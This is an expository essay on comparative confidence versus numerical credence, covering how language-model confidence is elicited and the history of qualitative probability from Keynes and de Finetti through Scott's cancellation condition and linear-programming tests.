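# Comparative confidence and numerical credence in language models

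## Comparisons, numbers and what a language model can be asked

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who is fairly sure that tonight's stew will turn out well might have a credence of 0.7 in that claim. Konek argues in *Comparative Probabilities* that credences matter because they help to explain choices. For example, a donor decides whether to give cash to the poor or pay for infrastructure based on her credences about the price of bulk food and shipping and how much good she thinks each result would do.

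People often have some confidence in a claim without having a number in mind. Comparative confidence is being more, less or equally confident in one claim compared with another. Eva (2023), in *Comparative Learning*, gives the example of being more confident that Olivia is on the sofa than that it will rain tomorrow in Windhoek. Elliott, in *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, distinguishes such comparisons, which always involve two claims and have no degree, from credences, which are degrees of confidence in a single claim. All of an agent's comparative confidences together make up the agent's confidence ordering. They may contradict each other, so this may not be an ordering in the strict sense.

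Comparativism is the view that comparative confidence is more fundamental than numerical credence. For a comparativist, the 0.7 attached to the stew only shows where that claim ranks among the cook's other opinions, for example above the claim that a tossed coin will land heads and below the claim that the shops will open tomorrow. In *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism* (2020), Elliott explains the idea by comparing credence to mass. To say that one stone is twice as massive as another is to say, roughly, that it is as massive as two copies of the other joined together. Kilograms are a convenient way to keep track of such facts, and comparativists hope to account for credences in the same way. The view has a long history, and Eva counts John Maynard Keynes, Bruno de Finetti and Bernard Koopman among those who took comparisons to be the basic attitude.

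Two common conditions on a confidence ordering are completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two claims, the agent is either more confident in one or equally confident in both. In Konek's counterexample, most people have no view on whether copper is more likely to pass £2 a pound by some future year than nickel is to pass £3, which is different from finding the two equally likely. Someone who finds them equally likely should favor copper after a small piece of news in its favor, but someone with no view may still have none. Transitivity requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A commuter who is more confident that the bus will be late than that it will rain, and more confident that it will rain than that the office will be shut, should be more confident that the bus will be late than that the office will be shut. Few philosophers dispute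 transitivity as a standard for rational agents, but completeness is more controversial. Eva does without it, and Konek reports the argument that people with little evidence ought to have gaps in their opinions.

### Consistency, numbers and explanation

An agent's comparisons can be consistent without determining exact probabilities, as a small case from Konek shows. A car is behind one of three doors. A contestant is more confident that it is behind door A than door B, and more confident that it is behind B than C, and has no further opinions. These comparisons are consistent in the sense that probabilities can respect all of them. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C work, but so do 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. These assignments differ even on whether A is more likely than B and C together.

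If the contestant were also more confident in C than in A, the comparisons would run in a circle and no numbers would fit them. Some complete and transitive orderings also match no probabilities, because probabilities must be additive. To get from a consistent ordering to definite numbers, the agent needs a richer set of comparisons. One source is the known-chance comparison, which sets a claim against an event of agreed probability, such as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. A contestant who finds door A likelier than drawing one of tickets 1 to 49, but less likely than drawing one of tickets 1 to 51, has a credence close to 0.5 in A, provided her confidence in the draws matches their chances.

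Even if the comparisons are consistent and rich enough to fit only one set of numbers, it remains open whether the comparisons explain the numbers or the numbers explain the comparisons. One runner places ahead of another because her time was shorter, so the times explain the placing. A chess rating works the other way round, since officials compute it from games won and lost. Comparativists think credences are like ratings. As Elliott states their claim, an agent has her degrees of belief "in virtue of" her comparisons. Their opponents think credences are more like running times. Both camps can accept the same ordering, so even a thorough test of consistency cannot decide between them.

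### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a token probability, the probability that this token comes next, and these probabilities sum to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example "Who directed Fight Club?" After the model computes the token probabilities for this text, the software running the model picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities. If it picks "David", it adds "David" to the text and runs the model again, and this time it may pick "Fincher". It repeats this step to produce longer answers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers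 until its predictions fit a very large body of text, and these numbers determine the probabilities it computes.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that these probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. "David" might get a low probability merely because many answers would start with "The film". Whether there is any belief behind the text is disputed. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, and that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. We can study what a model's comparisons could support without settling that dispute, because a set of choices is consistent or inconsistent whether or not the model believes anything.

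### Four ways of asking

Researchers have four main ways of asking how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One is to look at token probabilities. Some researchers might ask the model "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and take the probability it gives "True", say 0.75, as its credence. Others use the probability of the answer itself, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways to do so. If "David" has a probability of 0.8, and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.9 after "David", the full name has a probability of 0.72. A common correction for length, which takes the geometric mean over the tokens, gives about 0.85 for the same answer. Some services don't return token probabilities through their interfaces, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and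 Rücklé, 2026) names OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among them.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. A researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the model answers "75%", which is its stated confidence. Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this, but the numbers tend to bunch. Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B classify film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence each time. It used only eight different values over the whole test set, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. This seriously limits comparisons, because eight values can sort thousands of claims into only eight ranks, with huge ties. They recovered much finer distinctions by weighting each possible digit by its token probability, which gave at least 630 distinct values on every dataset they tried.

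Coarse numbers can still be informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical model that infers an underlying belief from many different responses to the same case. The paper then measures how much of the statistical model's predictive success remains when it is given only the stated probability. Over 90% remains for the most capable language models, but the stated probability is a much poorer summary for weak ones.

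Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without asking it for a number. The researcher asks the model "Who directed Fight Club?" many times and counts the answers. In Keeling and Street's illustration, 95 replies of "David Fincher" out of 100 suggest a confidence of around 95%, while 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Quentin Tarantino would suggest 40% confidence in Fincher. When the model answers immediately and its replies are sampled from its unaltered token probabilities, these frequencies estimate the probabilities of the answers. When the model writes out some reasoning first, sampling and reading the probabilities directly can give different results, because each run may arrive at a different name. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, so researchers often settle for few runs. Merdjanovska and colleagues used four, which allows at most four levels of confidence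 in the chosen answer.

It is not clear which of these numbers is best. A common standard is calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims to which a model gives 80% should be true. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* collects conflicting findings. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. These findings conflict partly because the method that looks better can depend on which measure researchers use, even when the answers are the same.

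The remaining method is to ask the model which of two claims it is more confident in, such as that Fincher directed *Fight Club* or that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The reply picks out one claim but doesn't indicate how large the difference in confidence is. This method is recent, and Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, believed theirs was the first study to estimate a model's confidence from such comparisons. In their slightly different version, the model first answers two questions, then sees both questions with its answers and has to say which one it is more confident it answered correctly. The comparison therefore involves the claim that Fincher directed the film only if the model answered "David Fincher" to the film question. If it answered "Sofia Coppola", the comparison would involve the claim that she directed it.

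Shrivastava and colleagues offer a reason to expect comparisons to work better than numerical scores. Training text contains few good examples of people grading their own confidence, so a model has little basis for distinguishing 85% from 90%. Judging which of its answers to two questions is more likely to be correct is a simpler, binary task, and the second question gives the model a reference point.

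Choices are also useful for the dispute about comparativism because they can test whether a model's comparisons are transitive. Token probabilities, stated numbers and sampling frequencies all assign a number to each claim, which automatically puts the claims in a complete and transitive order. The numbers can still go wrong in other ways, for example by giving 0.9 to Fincher and 0.3 to Tarantino as the film's sole director, but they cannot rank claims in a circle. Since choices can be circular, a transitive set of them is a finding about the model. The reply format that Shrivastava and colleagues prescribe does not test completeness, however, because it only allows the model to name the question it is more confident about, and not to answer "equally confident" or "no opinion". A model in the position of Konek's metal-price agnostic would have to pick a question anyway, and the resulting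 data would look complete because the prompt allowed nothing else.

### Confidence, quantity and quality

Many experiments that present a model with pairs do not test its confidence. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Such a question asks for a ranking of rivers by length, and a model could answer it without any doubt about either river. A ranking by length can easily be the reverse of a ranking by confidence. It is reasonable to be more confident that the Danube is longer than 1,000 kilometers than that the Nile is longer than 6,500, although the Nile is the longer river. Lehmann and colleagues also asked each model for the lengths themselves, and found that its choices often contradicted its own figures. Researchers could check confidence in the same way,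 by comparing a model's choice between two claims with the confidence it states for each.

Other experiments compare the quality of two answers. A prompt in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) shows the model a question with two responses, asks which response better answers it, and then asks for a score from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence in that verdict. Only the score is about confidence, since the verdict is about merit and a clear, detailed response might win while getting the facts wrong. A small change in wording can affect which of these a comparison is about. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) describes a test that asks which of two candidate answers to a trivia question is more likely to be correct. With "David Fincher" and "Quentin Tarantino" as the candidates, that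 would compare the model's confidence in two rival claims. If the test asked which answer was "better", the model might instead compare them on merit.

Much of the evidence on whether models choose consistently comes from comparisons of quantity or quality, not confidence. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and which person a runaway car should hit. If a model's choices among jokes run in a circle, they do not follow a single ranking, but concluding anything about the model's confidence ordering requires assuming that the same fault occurs there. That assumption is safer for some faults than for others. Lehmann and colleagues found that the order in which a prompt mentions two items was the strongest shortcut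 in every model they tested, and there is no obvious reason why it would not also affect questions about confidence. Circles among jokes, however, could arise because jokes can be funny in several ways, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for two claims that are each simply true or false.

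## 1921 to 1954: Numbers built from comparisons

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that comparisons between probabilities come before numbers, and that many probabilities have no numerical value. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he treats probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, which determines how confident it is rational to be in the conclusion given that evidence. One of his examples is a lawsuit over a newspaper beauty contest. Readers' votes had cut 6,000 entrants to 50, of whom 12 would win prizes. One of the 50 sued because she had no fair opportunity to attend the final selection. An appeal judge put the average chance of success at about one in four. Keynes replies that this figure leaves out part of the evidence. The woman had come first in her district, which plainly gave her a better chance than finalists who had not, but nobody could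 work out how much better.

Sometimes even a comparison is impossible. Keynes thinks that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that a walker's decision about whether to take an umbrella is then arbitrary. Similarly, if one scientific generalization rests on more experiments and another on more varied ones, there may be no answer as to which is more probable.

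Keynes explains these gaps by comparing probability to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles one in blue morocco and one in red calf more than it resembles one in blue calf. But there may be no fact about whether it is more like the blue morocco, which shares its leather, or the red calf, which shares its color. Similarly, he thinks many paths lead from impossibility to certainty. One probability is greater than another if it lies further along the same path, but probabilities on different paths may have no order.

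For Keynes, probabilities have numbers only in the special case of several equally probable alternatives. If n of them together make up certainty, each has a probability of 1/n. He thinks people expect numbers everywhere because they judge that a probability lies between two others that have numbers, and conclude that it must have one too. He considers this inference a mistake. His objection is a challenge to his successors, because they built numbers by placing claims between others in this way.

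### De Finetti's axioms

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected Keynes's logical relations. He held that probability is only a particular person's confidence and that objective probability does not exist. According to Gillies in *The subjective theory*, de Finetti dated his first complete account of this view to April 1928. He set out its philosophical side in a 1931 paper.

*Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad* (de Finetti, 1931) derives the rules of probability in two ways. The first defines a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays one lira if it happens. Suppose she prices victory for one Italian competitor at 0.60, victory for the only other Italian at 0.20, and an Italian victory at 0.75. An opponent can buy a 100-lira ticket on an Italian victory from her for 75 lire and sell her 100-lira tickets on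 the two competitors for a total of 80, making 5 lire whoever wins. De Finetti knew that readers might suspect that such prices reflect a taste for risk as well as confidence, so he added a second derivation that uses only her judgments of which of two events is more probable. Twenty years later, in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), he still wrote that the subjective theory "can be founded by a criterion of mere comparison, in qualitative form".

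The table gives his axioms in their usual later form. A ≽ B means that the person is at least as confident in A as in B, A ≻ B means that she is more confident in A, and A ∼ B means that she is equally confident in both. Ω is the certain claim, ∅ is the impossible claim, and A ∪ B is the claim that A or B is true.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two claims | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
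| Transitivity | If A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Nothing below the impossible | No claim ranks below the impossible one | A ≽ ∅ |
| Certain above impossible | The certain claim ranks above the impossible one | Ω ≻ ∅ |
| Additivity | Adding the same separate possibility to two claims never changes which ranks higher | If Z cannot be true together with A or with B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ Z ≽ B ∪ Z |

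Any probability function p satisfies all five conditions. Ranking claims by p is complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. No claim ranks below the impossible one because p(∅) is 0 and no probability is negative, and the certain claim ranks above it because p(Ω) is 1. Additivity holds because, when Z is disjoint from A and B, p(A ∪ Z) = p(A) + p(Z) and p(B ∪ Z) = p(B) + p(Z), so adding Z to both A and B preserves their order.

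If an ordering breaks any of these axioms, therefore, no probability function agrees with it, meaning that none ranks claims exactly as the ordering does. Konek applies this to the contestant choosing among three doors. Because she is more confident in A than in B, additivity requires her to be more confident in "A or C" than in "B or C". She has no view on how those two compare, so no probability function agrees with her ordering, even though her comparisons are consistent.

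De Finetti's 1931 version was stricter in that it ranked every uncertain claim strictly between the impossible and the certain. Some probability functions don't do this. A dart thrown at a line might hit the exact midpoint, but the usual probability for that is 0. De Finetti accepted that some claims could rank above the impossible and still be too improbable to get a number above 0.

He regarded additivity as the essential axiom, and the usual numerical scale as merely the most convenient of infinitely many. One of his examples replaces every probability p with 2^p − 1. The scale still runs from 0 to 1 and all claims keep their order, but heads on a fair coin now gets about 0.414. To combine two incompatible claims with values x and y, we calculate x + y + xy instead of x + y. For heads or tails, this gives 0.414 + 0.414 + 0.172 = 1. The new numbers describe the same opinions, so choosing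 between the scales is like choosing between miles and kilometers, although the conversion is more complicated.

### From equal parts to a number

To see how comparisons can produce a number, suppose Keynes's walker satisfies all the axioms and wonders whether it will rain. She considers a lottery with ten tickets, exactly one of which will win, and finds all ten equally likely to win. An agreeing probability function must give each ticket 1/10, because the ten equal probabilities have to add up to 1. She is more confident that it will rain than that one of tickets 1 to 3 will win, but less confident than that one of tickets 1 to 4 will. Her probability for rain must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.4.

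With a hundred tickets, she can be more precise. If rain falls between tickets 1 to 34 and tickets 1 to 35, its probability is between 0.34 and 0.35. In general, let k(X, n) be the largest number of parts, out of n equal ones, that together rank no higher than claim X. The probability of X lies between k(X, n)/n and (k(X, n) + 1)/n, an interval that shrinks as n grows. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, writes the result as

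p(X) = lim k(X, n)/n as n → ∞

and compares it to measuring the area of a shape by counting the squares it covers on finer and finer grids.

This works only if it doesn't matter which lottery the walker uses. De Finetti proved that it doesn't, using the qualitative equivalent of a common denominator. Suppose she compares three tickets from a ten-ticket lottery with one ticket from a four-ticket lottery. The tickets in a third lottery, which has forty, can be sorted into ten bundles of four, and by additivity the bundles are all equally likely to include the winner. If one bundle were likelier than one ticket in the ten-ticket lottery, every bundle would be likelier than every ticket in that lottery, and the ten bundles together would be likelier than the ten tickets together. That is impossible, because both are certain to include the winner. The same argument shows that a bundle cannot be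 less likely than a ticket, so by completeness they are equally likely. Three tickets out of ten therefore match twelve out of forty. Similarly, one ticket out of four matches ten out of forty, so the three tickets are likelier to include the winner than the one.

The resulting numbers also have to add up. Suppose that rain and snow exclude each other, and that on the hundred-ticket scale rain reaches 34 tickets but not 35, while snow reaches 12 but not 13. By additivity, "rain or snow" reaches at least 46 tickets but not 48. Adding the two whole numbers therefore gives an error of at most one ticket, which is 0.01 with a hundred tickets, 0.001 with a thousand, and approaches zero as the number of tickets grows.

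This method works only if the walker can compare rain with every group of tickets. Under black clouds and a high barometer, she might be more confident in rain than in tickets 1 to 20 and less confident in rain than in tickets 1 to 70, but have no opinion about how rain compares with the groups in between. A lottery with a million tickets would not help, because she would still have no opinion about those groups. Her comparisons would put the probability between 0.2 and 0.7, and Keynes would deny that it must have an exact value in that range. Completeness rules this case out by assumption. De Finetti considered his first three postulates, including completeness, too trivial to discuss at that point, but Keynes had devoted much of a chapter to denying completeness.

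### Koopman's scales and Savage's coin

De Finetti's axioms do not guarantee that equal parts exist. He pointed to urns and lotteries, whose symmetry leads almost everyone to judge the cases equally likely. Two later writers added axioms that guarantee a supply of equal parts.

In *The Axioms and Algebra of Intuitive Probability* (1940), the American mathematician Bernard Koopman took as basic a comparison involving four statements, in which one hypothesis given some evidence is no more probable than another hypothesis given other evidence. For instance, someone might find rain given black clouds no more probable than a late train given a strike. Koopman considered a numerical degree of belief "a mathematical construct", available only "under very special conditions", rather than part of our basic intuition of probability (quoted in Elliott 2020, *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial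 Belief*). Fine (1973), in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, explains that the comparisons come from the person's own intuition, subject to Koopman's axioms. In *The bases of probability*, also from 1940, Koopman described their grounds "as much of the aesthetic as of the logical order". He agreed with Keynes that some pairs may not be comparable.

Koopman's equal parts come from what he called an n-scale. An n-scale is a set of n statements, no two of which can be true together, that are all equally probable given that one of them is true. At least one of the statements must not be self-contradictory. The ten tickets are a 10-scale. His axiom requires an n-scale for every n, so the person needs opinions about equal divisions into seven parts, a thousand, a million and so on.

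She also has to judge the parts equally likely, which takes more than having no reason to favor any of them. Keynes had shown why with the example of a man whose country of residence is unknown. Someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries has no reason to think he is more likely to live in France than in Great Britain, in Ireland, or in the British Isles as a whole. But treating all three pairs as equally likely breaks the axioms. If Great Britain and France are equally likely, and Ireland has any chance at all, then the British Isles, which include both Great Britain and Ireland, must be more likely than France.

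Even with all these scales, a person with gaps in her opinions might not get a number for every claim. Two claims she ranks differently may also get the same number because, as Fine notes, Koopman's scale axiom guarantees only probabilities that never reverse her ranking. For example, de Finetti's tiny chances rank above the impossible but get a probability of 0.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived comparisons of confidence from preferences, and numbers from those comparisons. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if the train is late counts as more confident of rain than of a late train. Konek reads de Finetti as basing comparisons on preferences too, although de Finetti's 1931 paper describes confidence as something a person feels and bets as a way to measure it.

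Inferring comparisons of confidence from people's preferences makes the comparisons observable, but preferences may reflect more than confidence. Neth cites a case from Daniel Ellsberg in which people's choices violate additivity. In the usual version, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", so adding yellow to both bets reverses their choice. If their bets reflect their confidence, no probabilities can match it. But they may dislike betting on unknown odds, in which case their choices are a poor guide to their confidence.

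Savage's axiom requires that if X ranks above Z, the person can divide the certain event into finitely many parts, each so small that X still ranks above "Z or this part". In symbols, if X ≻ Z, there are parts Y₁, …, Yₙ with X ≻ Z ∪ Yᵢ for every i. The axiom does not assume that equal parts exist. Savage argued for it with a coin. Suppose someone is slightly more confident that it will rain than that her train will be late. If she tosses a coin often enough, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that she still ranks rain above "the train will be late or the coin will land in this sequence". The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of fifty tosses is all heads, which has a probability of about 0.5%.

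Neth explains that Savage's axioms then imply that, for every n, the person can divide the certain event into n parts she finds equally likely. The method of the previous section then gives every claim a single probability. Unlike Koopman's scales, these divisions also preserve every distinction in her ranking.

Savage's axiom can hold only if there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose there were finitely many, as with the roll of a die, and let X be the lowest-ranked claim above the impossible one. The axiom requires a division of the possibilities into parts that all rank below X. Nothing ranks between X and the impossible claim, so every part would rank level with the impossible claim. By additivity, so would all the parts together, but together they are certain. The proof that equal parts exist also requires the person to rank some claims that combine infinitely many others. Nobody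 holds infinitely many separate opinions, and Neth doesn't think rationality requires such fine divisions. He treats the axiom as a condition for measuring exact probabilities, so on his view someone whose rankings violate it has not made a mistake.

### Few possibilities and no equal parts

The game-show contestant has only three possibilities to compare and may not find any two of them equally likely. We could ask her to imagine a lottery alongside the doors, but then the numbers would also depend on how she compares the doors with lottery tickets. It would be simpler if de Finetti's axioms alone guaranteed that her opinions about the doors fit some probabilities, even if those probabilities were not unique.

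With three doors, the axioms are enough to guarantee that some probabilities fit her ranking. Suppose she still ranks A above B and B above C, and gives C at least some chance. There are eight claims to rank, from "none of the doors" to "one of the three". The axioms settle every comparison except the one between A and "B or C". If she ranks A higher, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C fit. If she ranks them level, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit, and if she ranks A lower, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 do.

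De Finetti conjectured that every ordering of the claims about a finite set of possibilities that satisfies his axioms has an agreeing probability function (as stated in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, van Eijck and Renne 2014). There were no equal parts to provide a scale for the numbers, so settling the conjecture required a different method. It was shown to be false in 1959.

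## 1959 to 1964: When an ordering fits a probability

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted de Finetti's conjecture in 1959 with an ordering of the claims about five possibilities. Suppose exactly one of five candidates, a to e, will get a job. An employee following the selection has many opinions about who will get it, including the four in this table. These four come from van Eijck and Renne's version of the example, with the letters changed.

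| She is less confident in | than in | Fitting probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | p(d) < p(a) + p(c) |
| b or c | a or d | p(b) + p(c) < p(a) + p(d) |
| a or e | c or d | p(a) + p(e) < p(c) + p(d) |
| a, c or d | b or e | p(a) + p(c) + p(d) < p(b) + p(e) |

The left sides of the four inequalities add up to 2p(a) + p(b) + 2p(c) + 2p(d) + p(e), and so do the right sides. If all four inequalities held, this total would be smaller than itself, so no probabilities fit her opinions.

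These comparisons refute de Finetti only if they also belong to a complete ordering that satisfies all his axioms. We can construct one from a lottery in which candidates a, b, c, d and e hold 20, 38, 50, 69 and 98 tickets. We rank all 32 claims about who gets the job by their number of tickets. No two claims have the same number, and the ranking satisfies the axioms because it follows probabilities. The first three comparisons in the table hold by one ticket each (69 to 70, 88 to 89 and 118 to 119). The fourth fails, because "a, c or d" has 139 tickets and "b or e" has only 136. These two claims are neighbors in the ranking, since no claim has 137 or 138 tickets. We now swap them and leave everything else in place.

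All four comparisons now hold, and the ordering is still complete and transitive. The swap could break additivity only if we could add a candidate to both swapped claims, or remove one from both, and so link them to another pair. We can't, because each of the five candidates is in exactly one of the two claims. The new ordering therefore satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms, although no probability function agrees with it.

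The employee's opinions come very close to fitting probabilities. If the candidates' chances were in the proportions 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, the two claims in each row of the table would be equally likely, and none of her other comparisons would be reversed. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, call such an ordering almost representable. They build larger counterexamples by starting from probabilities that produce ties and then breaking the ties in conflicting directions. They also note that a counterexample needs at least five possibilities, because with fewer, every ordering without ties that satisfies de Finetti's axioms has an agreeing probability function.

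### What additivity misses

De Finetti's additivity axiom applies only to claims that cannot be true together. The contradiction above comes from adding p(d) to p(a) + p(c) + p(d), which counts d twice. No claim about the candidates has that total as its probability, because "d, or else a, c or d" means the same as "a, c or d".

A fair coin would supply the missing copies. Suppose the employee also expects a coin toss and thinks that, whoever gets the job, heads and tails are equally likely. She can then divide "d gets the job" into two equally likely claims that exclude each other, one with heads and one with tails. Take the left column of the table, and combine d, "b or c" and "a or e" with heads, and "a, c or d" with tails. These four claims do not overlap, and together they cover every case of heads, plus the cases in which a, c or d gets the job and the coin lands tails. The right column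 can cover exactly the same cases without overlap:

- a with heads, or c with heads
- a with tails, or d with heads
- c with tails, or d with tails
- b with heads, or e with heads

Each claim from the left column still ranks below its partner from the right column, since the coin halves both. By additivity, the four left claims combined rank below the four right claims combined. But the two combinations are the same claim, and a claim cannot rank below itself, so the employee cannot extend her ordering to the coin without breaking one of de Finetti's axioms.

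*Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) proves that additivity is enough for all valid reasoning about comparisons if we add a rule that allows this kind of splitting. This also explains why Savage needed nothing stronger than additivity. His axioms guarantee divisions into equal parts, which serve the same purpose as the coin.

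### The cancellation condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found a condition that works without a coin. The logician Dana Scott gave it a more convenient algebraic form in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964). It concerns two equally long lists of claims, A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ, in which claims may appear more than once. The lists are balanced if each possibility makes equally many claims true in both. The cancellation condition is:

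If the lists are balanced, and Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ.

We can treat each claim as a ticket that pays one pound if the claim is true. Two balanced lists are then two bundles of tickets that pay the same total whatever happens. The condition prohibits ranking every ticket in one bundle as at least as likely to pay as its partner in the other, and some ticket as strictly more likely. The employee violates this condition because she thinks each ticket in the right column of the table is more likely to pay than its partner on the left, even though both columns pay two pounds if a, c or d gets the job and one pound if b or e does.

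Transitivity and additivity are special cases of the condition. Transitivity follows from the lists A, B, C and B, C, A, which are balanced because they contain the same claims. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, the condition implies A ≽ C. Additivity follows from the lists A, B ∪ Z and B, A ∪ Z, where Z is a claim that excludes both A and B. If A ≽ B, the condition implies A ∪ Z ≽ B ∪ Z, and a similar pair of lists gives the converse.

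By Scott's theorem, any ordering of the claims about a finite set of possibilities has an agreeing probability function exactly when the ordering is complete, ranks no claim below the impossible one, ranks the certain claim above the impossible one, and satisfies the cancellation condition for lists of every length.

The condition is much harder to check than de Finetti's axioms because it must hold for every length. For orderings without ties, Conder and Slinko measure the difficulty by the number of different comparisons that a conflict involves. Conflicts among two or three comparisons already violate de Finetti's axioms, so the smallest conflicts that those axioms don't rule out involve four. With five possibilities, it is enough to check for conflicts among up to four comparisons, and with six possibilities, among up to five. The mathematician Peter Fishburn conjectured that this pattern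 continues, so that six would be enough for seven possibilities. Conder and Slinko refuted this with an ordering of the claims about seven possibilities in which no six comparisons conflict but some seven do.

Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of axioms about comparisons can replace the whole series unless we add something like the splitting rule. For any fixed number, there is an ordering in which no set of that many comparisons conflicts, yet no probabilities fit the ordering.

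### Why the condition is enough

Every probability function satisfies the cancellation condition. If two lists are balanced, the probabilities of their claims add up to the same total, so the probabilities in one list cannot all be at least as high as their partners in the other, with at least one higher. It is harder to show that an ordering without such conflicts always fits some probabilities. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, describes Scott's technique as basically solving finite sets of inequalities.

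The first step of the proof is to write each claim as a vector, a row of numbers with a 1 for each candidate who would make the claim true and a 0 for the rest. With the candidates in order from a to e, "a or c" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and d is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting the lower-ranked claim's vector from the higher-ranked claim's vector represents the comparison as a single vector, here (1, 0, 1, −1, 0).

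Probabilities also form a vector, w = (p(a), p(b), p(c), p(d), p(e)). To find the probability of a claim, we multiply each entry of its vector by the matching entry of w and add up the results. If we do the same with the vector of a comparison, we get the difference between the two claims' probabilities. To fit the ordering, the probabilities must make this difference positive for every strict comparison and zero for every tie.

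Geometrically, the vectors for which the result is zero form a plane through the origin (with five candidates, its four-dimensional equivalent), and w is perpendicular to it. Finding probabilities therefore means finding a plane that contains the vectors of all the ties and has the vectors of all the strict comparisons on one side.

When might there be no such plane? Think of each strict comparison as an arrow, and of a walker who may follow any of the arrows, as often as she likes, but never backward. If all the arrows point to the same side of some plane, every step takes her further from it and she can never return to her starting point. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin published in 1951 implies the converse. If no suitable plane exists, some combination of steps, including at least one strict comparison, leads back to the start. Because all the vectors consist of whole numbers, she can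 always do this in a whole number of steps. The table's four comparisons are an example:

(1, 0, 1, −1, 0) + (1, −1, −1, 1, 0) + (−1, 0, 1, 1, −1) + (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

A walk that returns to the start is a list of comparisons in which every candidate appears equally often on the higher and the lower side. The two sides form a pair of balanced lists that violates the cancellation condition. If an ordering satisfies the condition, no such walk exists, so a suitable plane must exist. The vector perpendicular to that plane gives each candidate a weight. The weights cannot be negative, because no claim ranks below the impossible claim, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities.

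### Testing a finite list of comparisons

Nobody has to search through balanced lists by hand. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, can test any finite list of comparisons, including an incomplete one. The unknowns are a margin m and the probabilities of the possibilities, which must be at least 0 and add up to 1. The constraints are:

- p(A) − p(B) ≥ m for every comparison A ≻ B
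- p(A) − p(B) ≥ 0 for every comparison A ≽ B
- p(A) − p(B) = 0 for every comparison A ∼ B

The program then looks for the largest possible m. If that value is positive, the program has found probabilities that fit the ordering. If it is zero or negative, or if nothing satisfies the constraints, no probabilities fit.

For the first three comparisons in the table, the largest margin is 1/3, reached when a, c and d each have probability 1/3. With the fourth comparison included, the constraints add up to 0 ≥ 4m, so the margin cannot be positive. The largest possible margin is then 0, reached for instance by probabilities in the proportions 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10. When a list of comparisons fails, the same calculation can show how many times to count each one to get a contradiction. Here, each is counted once. The calculation identifies a set of comparisons that conflict, but not which of them to give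 up.

The program can become very large. Twenty logically unrelated claims can be true or false in 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and each combination has its own unknown probability. Ibeling and colleagues present a proof that if any assignment of probabilities fits a list, so does one that gives positive probability to no more combinations than there are constraints. So whenever a solution exists, there is a short one that can be checked quickly, though it may be hard to find. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

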